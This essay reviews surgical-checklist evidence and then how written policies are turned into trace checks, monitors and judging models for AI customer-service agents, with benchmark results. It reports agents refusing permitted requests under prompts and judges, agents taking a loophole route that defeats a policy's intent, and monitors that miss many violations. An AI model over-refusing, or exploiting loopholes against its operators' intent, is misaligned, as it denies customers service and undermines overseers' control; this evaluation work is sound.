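In 2010 the government of Ontario began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations from before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 from afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have helped a little but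 almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

Ontario's patients had less to gain from a checklist, since about 61% of them went home the same day, compared with 10% in the eight-hospital study, and a fifth had eye operations. Even in the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths at the four high-income hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. But complications at those four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Ontario had no comparable fall. Urbach and colleagues counted Ontario's complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than the trained data collectors Haynes and colleagues used in the eight hospitals.

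Neither study had a control group, so other changes could have hidden an effect or produced one. Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works. Haugen's *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* has since reported such a trial. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using the checklist at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Complications fell clearly, hospital stays got shorter, and deaths fell somewhat. This is the best evidence that the checklist itself can help patients in a rich country. However, the trial took place in two Norwegian hospitals, which may have used the checklist more carefully than hospitals across a province that were ordered to adopt it.

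Larger studies are also inconclusive. Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, studied 44,814 patients in 27 countries. Patients whose teams used the checklist had about half the odds of dying but were just as likely to have complications, which is strange because the checklist is meant to prevent complications. Abbott and colleagues warn that hospitals that routinely use the checklist may simply give better care. When they pooled 11 studies, the odds of death were 25% lower with the checklist, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

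### Checklists that staff use and checklists they only tick

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals consistently reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covered an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

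Video recordings suggest that figures like these can hide incomplete checks. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records, in which a nurse ticks off each of 28 items. Staff had completed 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the recordings. For the check before the first cut, which took a median of about 40 seconds, the records showed 95% completion and the recordings again showed 47%.

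The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently read a patient's wristband got no credit. Staff therefore probably checked more than 47% of the items, but much of the benefit is supposed to come from saying them aloud. The researchers also scored whether each stage of the checklist took place at all, and the first two stages did in 100% of operations. A hospital could truthfully report full compliance for the same operations in which staff said fewer than half of the items. Similarly, a company that rewarded an agent for recorded compliance would be rewarding it for marking items as done, whether or not it had done them properly.

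How teams use the checklist may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and where deaths fell only among the patients in those operations. This comparison isn't fair, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. Most studies don't report enough to make even this comparison. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described at all how teams completed the checklist. Those studies showed clearer benefits for communication and safety culture than for patients.

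### How checklists work on people, and whether they would work on agents

*Catching forgotten steps.* People leave out familiar steps when they are tired, rushed or interrupted. An agent doesn't get tired, but it can still leave out a step, such as asking a customer to confirm before it changes a booking, so this benefit plausibly carries over. It may even be easier to get, because an ordinary program can look for the confirmation in the agent's trace, whereas in Copenhagen the only routine evidence that a check had happened was a nurse's tick. But an agent's own report that it has considered the risks is no better evidence than a tick.

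The checklist is meant to make people who are busy with different tasks in an operating room stop and attend to the same patient. In the Copenhagen recordings, about 76% of those present did stop. A company can easily halt an agent between any two tool calls, but the halt does little by itself because the agent resumes with the same information. The pause is useful if something new happens during it, such as a fresh look at the database or a person's approval. I expect the benefit to carry over to agents only when someone designs the pause to include such a step.

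Checklists can make it easier for junior staff to speak up. A nurse who thinks the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee may hesitate to say so, but when the checklist requires the whole team to confirm the site, raising the doubt is part of the nurse's job. This benefit doesn't apply to an agent working alone, because it has no colleague who might be afraid to speak. A company could set up a second agent to check the first, but it would have to give that agent access to the facts and the power to stop the work, which a checklist alone doesn't provide.

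### Work as written and work as done

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes between work as procedure writers imagine it and work as people actually do it. In Copenhagen, the written procedure has the team go through the items together before anaesthesia. In the recordings, staff covered them in no particular order while preparing equipment, and people came and went. Hollnagel argues in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that small adjustments like these explain why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly. Workers in a labour dispute can severely slow an organisation just by following every rule to the letter.

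Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, describes two views of procedures in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations that Fail* (2003). The first is that following the procedure is the safest way to do the job, and accidents happen when people depart from it. The second, which Dekker favours, is that no procedure can anticipate every situation, and safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to apply it. He points out that when someone gets hurt, workers can be blamed for being inflexible if they stuck to a rule that didn't fit, or for breaking the rules if they departed from it.

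Two aviation accidents show that departing from a checklist can help or do harm. In January 2009 a flock of geese knocked out both engines of an airliner just after take-off from New York. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft was at high altitude, with far more time. The captain switched on the auxiliary power unit well before the checklist called for it, which American investigators later found had helped. Everyone survived the landing on the Hudson River. In 2014 the crew of a private jet in Massachusetts tried to take off with the flight controls locked, and all seven people on board died. A routine check would have revealed the problem. The investigators found that the pilots had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

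Both crews deviated from the written order. The airline captain did so in response to the situation he faced, while the private pilots were following a habit that had never yet caused them trouble. A program that compared each crew's actions with the checklist would have flagged both deviations without identifying which one was dangerous.

### From people to agents

In Michigan and the eight hospitals, a written list helped as part of a programme that also included training and changes to the workplace. The people using it already had the skills that an item such as "evaluate the airway" requires. A model may lack those skills, so the studies don't show that written procedures will help AI agents. The only way to find out whether written instructions improve a model's work is to test it with and without them.

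Agents don't resent checklists, and they are easier to monitor than hospital staff. But the evidence on how well procedures work for people also comes from workplaces where staff quietly corrected them. If a refund policy has worked well for years, that may be partly because clerks ignore a bad rule or ask a supervisor about odd cases. An agent that follows the policy literally could apply the bad rule to every customer, and one that adapts the rule badly could repeat that mistake just as widely. Before giving an agent a procedure that people already use, a company should watch how they use it and ask about every step they skip.

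## How is a written procedure turned into checks on an agent?

Before a program can check an agent's trace against a sentence in a manual, someone has to turn the sentence into a test with a definite answer. In recent projects, a language model usually writes the first draft of that test. One invented rule can illustrate the steps and several of the ways they go wrong.

### One refund rule, step by step

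Suppose a shop's policy contains this rule: "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund. Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days. A supervisor must approve any refund over $100." The translator starts by listing the facts the rule depends on and finding where each one appears in the trace:

- *Identity*: the result that the identity-check tool returns.
- *Delivery date*: the order record that the lookup tool returns.
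- *Amount*: the figure that the agent enters in the refund tool.
- *Approval*: the supervisor's reply, which arrives through an approval tool.

These facts go into a logical condition. The agent may issue a refund only if:

verified AND days since delivery ≤ 30 AND (amount ≤ $100 OR approved)

The condition doesn't specify the order of events, so an agent that paid first and verified the customer afterwards would still satisfy it by the end of the conversation. Expressing "before" requires an ordering constraint, which logicians write in linear temporal logic. This adds operators such as U ("until") and G ("always") to ordinary logic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a formula for a similar rule, that a policy check must come before any refund: (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. The formula holds if the agent issues no refund until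 it has run the check, or issues no refund at all. Without the second half, every conversation that involved neither a check nor a refund would count as a violation.

The test is then a short program that reads the trace from the top. It starts with every fact unknown and updates the facts after each tool result. Whenever it reaches a refund call, it evaluates the condition using only what has happened so far. If the condition is false or still unknown, the verdict is a violation at that step. Here are two traces for the same $60 refund:

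| Step | Compliant trace | Non-compliant trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check succeeds | Lookup shows delivery 12 days ago |
| 2 | Lookup shows delivery 12 days ago | Agent refunds $60 |
| 3 | Agent refunds $60 | Identity check succeeds |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail at step 2 |

The customer is genuine in both cases, so the shop loses nothing. But an agent that habitually pays before checking the customer's identity will eventually pay an impostor.

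Even for this rule, the translator has to make choices that the shop never wrote down, such as whether a failed identity check counts as "verifying" and whether two $60 refunds on the same order need approval. If the program tests each call separately, the agent can pay out $120 without a supervisor's approval, so the program may need to keep a running total.

### Outcome checks and trace checks

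An outcome check tests only the end state, such as whether the right refund went out. A trace check tests whether the agent took the required steps in the required order and avoided forbidden ones. An outcome check would pass both traces in the table, including the one that broke the rule.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often this happens on τ²-bench, which succeeds Yao and colleagues' benchmark and adds a telecom company to its simulated airline and shop. Claude 3.7 reached the right end state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to follow the rules they had formalised, the figure fell to zero in all three domains. Much of the drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent to message the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude's passing traces broke it. Without that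 rule the three figures were 59%, 26% and 19%, which removed almost the whole gap in one domain. In a trace check, a minor breach like this counts the same as a skipped identity check unless someone gives the rules different weights.

The telecom gap is more worrying. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a GPT 5.4 agent with no extra guidance followed every applicable step in only 35% of the runs where it reached the right end state. Fixing a customer's phone involves a chain of diagnosing, instructing and verifying, and the paper classifies 54% of the telecom policy's requirements as ordered steps, compared with under 5% for the airline and the shop. Two of the researchers separately worked out the required order from the policy and then reconciled their versions. Trace checks are probably most useful for procedures like this one, where much of the text is about order.

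An agent can also follow the procedure and still get the wrong answer. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score research agents against checklists of required steps. On one of the 20 tasks, a question about Formula 1 results, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for process but identified the wrong drivers and got the total wrong. An agent using the larger GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored 84, losing points because it added up the total without the required code tool.

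### From a whole manual to a set of tests

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, now called SOPBench, that covers seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a library and a vehicle licensing office. (Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (2025) is a different benchmark, based on industrial procedures.) In SOPBench, an agent must check constraints before each action. These can apply alone, apply together, be alternatives, or form a chain with a fixed order. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must confirm that the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. A language model generates test cases by setting each condition to true or false. The agent should book the test if all three conditions hold and refuse if the slot is invalid.

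SOPBench gives the agent the rules as text and has the same rules as code in a parallel copy of the system. To pass, the agent must break no constraint, leave the database as the coded version would, and make the required checking calls before it acts. The last requirement catches an agent that guesses correctly without checking. However, SOPBench avoids the hardest part of translation because its English text comes from the formal constraints, while a company with an old manual has to derive the constraints from the text.

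In *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), software selects related passages from the manual, and a language model writes a realistic request with concrete names and amounts. The model then writes trace checks for that request. Separately, it writes a "world model" of the same passages, which sets out what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates the world model's rules. If it finds one, at least one of the two, the checks or the world model, is wrong, and a model proposes a repair. A later pass looks for checks that are too strict.

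In the paper's example, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The draft checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but did not require that order. Z3 produced a trace in which the agent assigned the worker first. The world model ruled this out, so the software added a check on the order.

Across six domains, 285 of 703 generated tests survived up to five rounds of repair and a final human inspection. For a 16,644-word manual on airline cabin safety, 43 of 164 survived. The surviving tests may over-represent the parts of each manual that are easy to formalise. Like ONCOCIN's rule checker, Z3 compares formal statements only with each other, so if the model misread a passage the same way twice, Z3 would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues looked for such repeated misreadings among the tests that passed and found none.

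Other projects use the formal version while the agent is working. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns SOPBench's constraints into a program that the agent carries out one step at a time. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide turns a policy into a workflow graph and tracks the agent's position in it. Xiao and colleagues write contracts, which pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For instance, if the authorisation service supplies a valid limit, the agent will refund no more than that limit. When something goes wrong, the contract helps an operator tell whether the agent or the service failed. The same contract can block a call before it runs or score a recorded trace afterwards.

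### Four places to apply a rule

A company can write the refund rule in the agent's prompt and rely on the agent to follow it. It can have a second model judge each call before it runs. It can use a symbolic monitor, an ordinary program that tracks the trace and blocks calls that break a rule. Or it can build the rule into the refund tool, so the tool rejects a forbidden refund whatever the agent decides (tool-level enforcement).

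Xiao and colleagues compared a prompt, a judging model and their own monitor on SOPBench. They used 40 tasks per domain and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stronger models have since surpassed. In the table, success is the percentage of permitted requests the agent completed, and safety is the percentage of forbidden requests that did not go through.

| Domain | Success, no procedure | Success, prompt | Success, judging model | Success, monitor | Safety, no procedure | Safety, prompt | Safety, judging model | Safety, monitor |
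|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 | 58 | 42 | 70 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Vehicle licensing | 100 | 72 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Healthcare | 90 | 52 | 20 | 83 | 48 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Hotel | 100 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Library | 80 | 48 | 22 | 80 | 25 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| University | 100 | 92 | 33 | 100 | 8 | 82 | 88 | 83 |
| Online market | 100 | 92 | 15 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
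| Mean | 91 | 64 | 24 | 90 | 32 | 94 | 98 | 98 |

The prompt and the judging model achieved safety largely by refusing too much. Prompted agents completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints but only 18% of those with ten or more. The monitor had almost no effect on task completion except in healthcare, where the agent sometimes gave up after a block although it could have tried again. The monitor also added the least time, a median of about 0.1 seconds per task, compared with 0.9 for the prompt and 1.3 for the judging model. With a weaker agent, safety fell from 94% to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under the monitor. The monitor could not make up for the weaker agent's lack of ability, however, and task success fell to 68%.

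The test behind these numbers favored the monitor, because Xiao and colleagues compiled its contracts from the same kind of constraint trees that SOPBench uses for grading. The experiment therefore shows what a monitor can do once somebody has a correct formal version of a procedure, but not how well anyone can produce that version from a manual. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software that the monitor was developed from.

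A judging model can also do much better than 24%. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave one the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for each tool. Whenever the model blocked a call, it told the agent what was missing. The paper compared this method on the simulated airline with ToolGuard, which attaches separate checking code to each tool and is close to building the rule into the tool itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts.

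| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents less reliable by blocking legitimate changes. PolicyGuard helped all three, but its developers ran the comparison, and with only 50 tasks, some of the individual gains could be due to chance. Their later system, PolicyGuide, also gave the judging model a workflow graph. It raised GPT 5.4's score on telecom from 19% to 61%, but costs about $0.40 per conversation. That expense may be justified for handling a cancelled flight but not for answering a question about opening hours.

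An agent's score also depends on how the prompt sets out the procedure. Yu, Yin and colleagues replaced SOPBench's official text for the bank with their compiled program, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from passing 70.4% of tasks to 86.4%. When their software also showed the model only the current step, about 570 characters instead of 10,000, the model passed 92.8% and got every refusal right. But the step-by-step version cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 75.2% to 48.8%, partly because the model kept running checks after it had finished the job. The software records skipped steps but doesn't block them, and Yu, Yin and colleagues advise building hard limits on irreversible actions into the tools.

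So where a check belongs depends on the rule. The refund tool can look up the delivery date and reject an order that is too old, which protects the shop whichever agent or employee uses the tool. A simple tool that looks at one call at a time can't detect whether an identity check came first, so a monitor should enforce the order. If a rule depends on what the customer meant, a judging model usually works better.

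### What the translation loses

*Vague terms.* If the shop's policy also let staff refund late returns "for a good reason", the translator could drop the exception, send every such case to a person, or invent a list of good reasons. Each choice changes the policy. The airline policy has a less obvious ambiguity. It requires a customer's confirmation before a change, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had to decide whether one confirmation could cover a batch of changes. If it could, 36.8% of an unguarded agent's changes broke the rules they checked, but if each change needed its own confirmation, 66.3% of the same changes did.

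Some rules depend on facts the system can't observe. A refund call contains an order number and an amount, but nothing to show whether the customer agreed. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard that had only the policy text, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a permitted change, because the judging model couldn't tell legitimate changes from violations. Some monitors search the conversation for listed phrases such as "yes, go ahead", but customers can agree in other words. Xiao and colleagues left out τ²-bench rules that depended on facts in the company's database.

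Gaps like these can be large even where the formal rules work well. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of violations, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to rules that the contracts didn't cover. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 recorded violations. The false alarm rate was under 1% for 19 of the 23 models. A company that saw only the alarms would have good reason to trust them, but it couldn't tell how many violations the contracts had missed.

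A language model can make mistakes when it turns a written policy into formal rules. Yu, Kim and Choi had one extract rules from the airline and retail policies for a monitor called NOMOS. The airline and retail policies tell the agent to authenticate the user before any action. From this instruction, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation would have got past that point. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. Their software had to repair or reject 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy, and a larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

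After the repairs, the monitor cut the share of the airline agent's changes that were violations from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also attempted only 116 changes, down from 353, yet it completed its tasks more consistently.

### Who checks the formal version?

Software can catch the mistakes that make a rule unworkable. NOMOS compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which is enough to find a rule that blocks its own precondition. It also replays the rules over old conversations. In one domain, this exposed a rule that looked sound but would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs. But comparing rules with the tool list would not reveal an error such as the model writing 60 days instead of 30 in the refund rule.

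Formal proof doesn't remove this problem either. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a function that checks where a refund is going before the agent can cancel an order, then proves in the proof language Lean that the function matches its specification. The model also writes the specification from the policy, and the proof doesn't cover that step, so someone who knows what the policy means still has to read the specification.

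The projects that take accuracy seriously therefore still use people. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a reviewer and leave fully automatic translation to future work. The PolicyGuide team compared each workflow with its source policy by hand. For *SOP-Bench*, experts wrote the original procedures, corrected the model's revisions, and checked the data, tool descriptions and tool code. All this takes a lot of skilled work before anyone tests an agent, but a company can reuse the result for every agent that works with the same policy and tools.

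A shop manager can check the translation by judging examples, without having to read temporal logic. The translator could show her refunds on day 30 and day 31, refunds of $100 and $101, and the pair of $60 refunds, each with the program's verdict. If a verdict surprises her, either the translation is wrong or the policy doesn't settle that case. The shop has to repeat this review when the policy changes and also when the tools change, because renaming one field in the refund tool can disable a rule that is still worded correctly.

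## Does a written procedure settle what the agent should do?

A policy loophole is a point where the written policy allows more than one defensible action. Turning a policy into checks reveals some loopholes. If nobody notices a loophole and a test accepts only one of those actions, an agent can follow the policy and still fail the test.

Cao looked for loopholes in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. In the 50 airline tasks, an agent books, changes and cancels flights and sometimes compensates passengers. In the 114 retail tasks, it cancels or changes pending orders and arranges returns and exchanges of delivered orders. Another language model plays the customer from a script, and an answer key lists the actions the agent should take.

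A task with two right answers would make the benchmark's score unreliable, so Yao and colleagues ran each of the original retail tasks more than 40 times, examined those the agent rarely passed, and revised the customers' scripts until they were certain no ambiguity remained. This works well for gaps in a script, such as a customer with two credit cards and no stated preference. It is less likely to expose an unclear policy, because whoever writes the answer key has already chosen one reading, perhaps without noticing another.

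### An audit of two policies

Cao's audit had two stages. In the first, an AI model suggested possible problems in each policy, clause by clause, and a person reviewed them before anyone looked at how agents had done. The aim was to find clauses that failed to cover the situation or deal with edge cases, did not fit with other clauses, or relied on something unstated.

The second stage examined failures by three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral's Mistral-Large-3. Each model attempted every task four times, for 1,968 runs in all. Cao counted a loophole as affecting a task only if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear, and a competent human could have defended the same decision. If the answer key was wrong under every reading of the policy, Cao classed the problem as an annotation error.

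The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. Cao sorts unclear clauses into five kinds:

- *Scope gap*: the policy doesn't address a situation at all. The airline bars changes to basic economy flights, but has no rule on whether an agent may get round this by cancelling the ticket and booking a new one.
- *Silence on an edge case*: a clause covers the topic but omits a particular case. A customer with a delayed flight can get a $50 certificate per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The clause doesn't cover a customer who wants the certificate and also wants to keep the flight.
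- *Implicit precondition*: a rule depends on something the policy never defines. An agent must transfer the customer to a human if it cannot handle the request, but "cannot" might mean that the tools don't allow it or that the policy forbids it.
- *Compositional ambiguity*: two rules are clear separately, but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may apply one and then the other. The main example is upgrading a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight.
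- *Conflicting clauses*: two clear rules contradict each other. The only candidate concerned travel insurance, which covers health and weather. It was unclear whether that limit applied to the right to cancel or only to the refund. Cao left this one out of the 17 because the answer key for the task was wrong on either reading.

The transfer rule causes particular trouble because it also limits how the agent can handle the other gaps. Unlike a clerk with a supervisor, the airline agent has no clear permission to ask what a rule means.

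### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

One clause of the airline policy reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another lets any reservation, including basic economy, "change cabin without changing the flights". Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight and will pay for an ordinary economy seat. The agent first upgrades only the cabin, which the policy allows. The customer now has an economy ticket, which allows flight changes, so the agent changes the flight.

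One argument for allowing this is that each step complies with the policy and the customer has paid any difference in fare. But the restriction may belong to the ticket as the airline first sold it, in which case an upgrade doesn't remove it. The policy doesn't specify whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. The table that ONCOCIN's rule checker produced would not have revealed this gap, because it listed the answer to one decision at a time, and the policy is unclear here only about whether the agent may take one step after the other.

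τ²-bench's answer keys took both sides. In one task, a customer wants to swap a connecting flight for a nonstop one on the same day and is willing to upgrade if necessary. The key expects the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. In another, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a later flight, and the key expects the agent to refuse everything. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route once in the emergency case and failed for it. Kimi also failed the nonstop task, where it argued that the restriction still applied after an upgrade.

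Claude Opus 4.5 found the same route in late 2025, and its developer, Anthropic, described it in two different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it an "insightful (and legitimate)" way to help a distressed customer. The model's system card describes it as a path to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent", and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic could defend both descriptions, which is good evidence that the policy doesn't settle whether an agent should take this route.

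### What the loopholes did to the scores

Five of the 17 loopholes affected a total of seven tasks in the benchmark, all of them airline tasks. The table shows how many of its four attempts each model passed.

| Task | What the policy leaves open | What the answer key expects | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compensation for a delay when the customer keeps the flight | Send $50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
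| 27 | The same | Send $150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Compensation for a business passenger who hasn't clearly asked to change or cancel | Send nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | Cancelling and rebooking to change the destination | Transfer to a human | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 29 | The same | Change the booking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Upgrading, then changing the flight | Do it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | The same | Refuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |

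The three models passed 37% of their attempts at the affected tasks and 51% of their attempts at the other 43. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on the affected ones, while the other two models' rates each fell by about five points. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, GPT-5, the strongest model, should have lost the least.

The compensation tasks explain much of GPT-5's gap. GPT-5 scored zero in all eight attempts because it treated changing or cancelling flights as a condition for getting a certificate. In one attempt, it changed the flights first and then sent a certificate for $150, the amount in the answer key. It still failed because the key left the flights unchanged. The benchmark's maintainers later removed the certificate from both answer keys, which matches GPT-5's reading.

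The 14-point difference across all three models is weaker evidence. Cao confirmed loopholes only in tasks where at least one run had failed, so any task that every model always passed stayed in the comparison group, which alone would produce some difference. Several failures also had nothing to do with the policy. All four of Kimi's attempts at task 2 ended in tool errors or missing data before compensation came up. In the family emergency, Mistral once cancelled a reservation just after concluding that it wasn't eligible.

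Even so, a faulty test can hide real differences between models. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 points to 16.2. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original airline tasks, but 87.8% and 77.4% respectively on a version that Anthropic had corrected. Those corrections covered other errors as well as loopholes. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the first version, including plainly incorrect answer keys. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) left the airline tasks out of its results "because of lower-quality ground truth grading".

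### Why the shop's loopholes did no harm

The retail policy is ambiguous on two points. An agent may use the tool for changing an order only "once per order", but it is unclear whether a failed call counts. It is also unclear whether a customer can return a changed order after it arrives. Neither ambiguity made any difference in 1,368 runs. Once an agent changes an order, the order's status is no longer "pending", and the tools reject any further change.

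The airline's tools leave much more to the agent than the shop's do. They contain 18 checks on what the agent enters, compared with 32 for the shop, and the policy states twice that the booking system won't check whether a rule applies. A reservation also stays open to further changes, so an agent can combine several steps. The airline's rules would also be harder to build into tools. Whether an agent may compensate a passenger depends on the complaint, whether the passenger is changing or cancelling, and the passenger's membership, insurance or cabin class, while the shop's rules depend mostly on an order's status.

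Cao proposes that ambiguity affects results when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce, because the agent then has to interpret it. This is plausible, but comparing two policies can't establish it. The airline has both the more complex policy and the weaker enforcement, so either could be responsible. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the airline's policy unchanged and adding a check that blocks flight changes on any ticket originally sold as basic economy. If the models then stopped diverging on the upgrade tasks, that would be evidence that enforcement matters.

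A check like that wouldn't make the policy any clearer. The programmer would have chosen one reading and applied it to every customer, possibly without anyone else at the airline knowing there was a choice. So consistent results in the shop don't prove that its tools enforce what the shop wanted.

### Correcting the tasks or correcting the policy

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with many tasks corrected, drawing on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from outsiders, including Anthropic. Cao compared the two versions and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven affected ones. The text of both policies stayed the same.

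The customer who wants a nonstop flight now asks the agent to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, and the answer key allows it. The customer with the family emergency now refuses any upgrade, and the key requires the agent to refuse the change. An airline that allowed the upgrade route would reach both results, so Cao slightly overstates the conflict between the new tasks by describing them as opposite answers under one unclear clause. The description does fit the original emergency task, which failed agents for using the route that the nonstop task required. τ³-bench still doesn't specify what should happen when the agent, rather than the customer, suggests the upgrade, so the next task on that point will raise the same question.

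Cao would add a sentence to the policy telling agents not to propose an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. Anthropic tried a stricter wording that made clear the aim was to prevent every path to a modification, and found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. Both would make the agent's work easier to check, but they are different policies. Under Cao's sentence, only customers who know about the upgrade trick can use it to get a new flight. Anthropic's wording might rule out even the permitted cancel-and-rebook offer in the sample case from Yao and colleagues. An airline would have to decide which customers it wanted to help before anyone could write the correct sentence.

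### Why procedures keep leaving gaps

Real procedures also leave out information an agent needs. *SOP-Bench*, a benchmark from Amazon, cites a three-page procedure for registering patients at the University of North Texas Health Science Center. Steps 4 and 6 both tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, without explaining how to do it or why it should be done twice. An experienced clerk might know that one check confirms the insurance is active and the other confirms it covers the visit. An agent with only the document has to guess, and might reasonably skip step 6 as a duplicate. *SOP-Bench* reports that such gaps are common in business procedures and that this kind of instruction confused its models.

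In its own test procedures, the team reduced vagueness by listing the permitted values for each piece of data. An instruction to calculate smoking risk by a "preferred methodology" became a choice between never, former and current smoker. But a detailed procedure can still require background knowledge. The team rated a seven-page registration procedure from another hospital network low on ambiguity but high on implicit knowledge.

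The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that careful drafting can't remove every gap. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but less clearly to a child's electric toy car. He thought such gaps remain because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

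The basic economy rule is an example. If the airline's purpose is to charge more for flexibility, the upgrade route serves it, because the customer pays the higher fare. But the route defeats the rule if its purpose is to hold people with cheap tickets to the flights they booked. Whoever wrote the rule may never have had to choose between these purposes, and in that case the agent can't find the answer by reading the rule more closely.

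Deciding in advance also costs money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court has to decide what counts as excessive. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is more likely to be worth the expense when the same situation comes up often.

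The airline's compensation clause worked as a standard in the benchmark, although it looks like a rule. Someone decided what it required when writing the answer key, which the agent never saw. A company whose agent talks to thousands of customers has a strong reason to make such decisions beforehand, because it makes each one once and the agent uses it every time. But a precise rule may cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. A ban on every way of getting a different flight would be overinclusive if it stopped a customer who was entitled to cancel and book again.

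### Gaps that people can find

A written policy with gaps still has an important advantage over unwritten practice, because people can find the gaps by reading it. All 17 loopholes were found from the text alone, and 12 of them had not yet appeared in a failed run. Once a gap is found, one new sentence can settle it for every customer and every future test. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that a capable model will follow the new sentence.

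When work has no written procedure, people discover that a question is unsettled only when they compare judgements on the same case. MYCIN's evaluators disagreed about penicillin, but the team had no shared text to amend, so the next group of evaluators could have disagreed in the same way.

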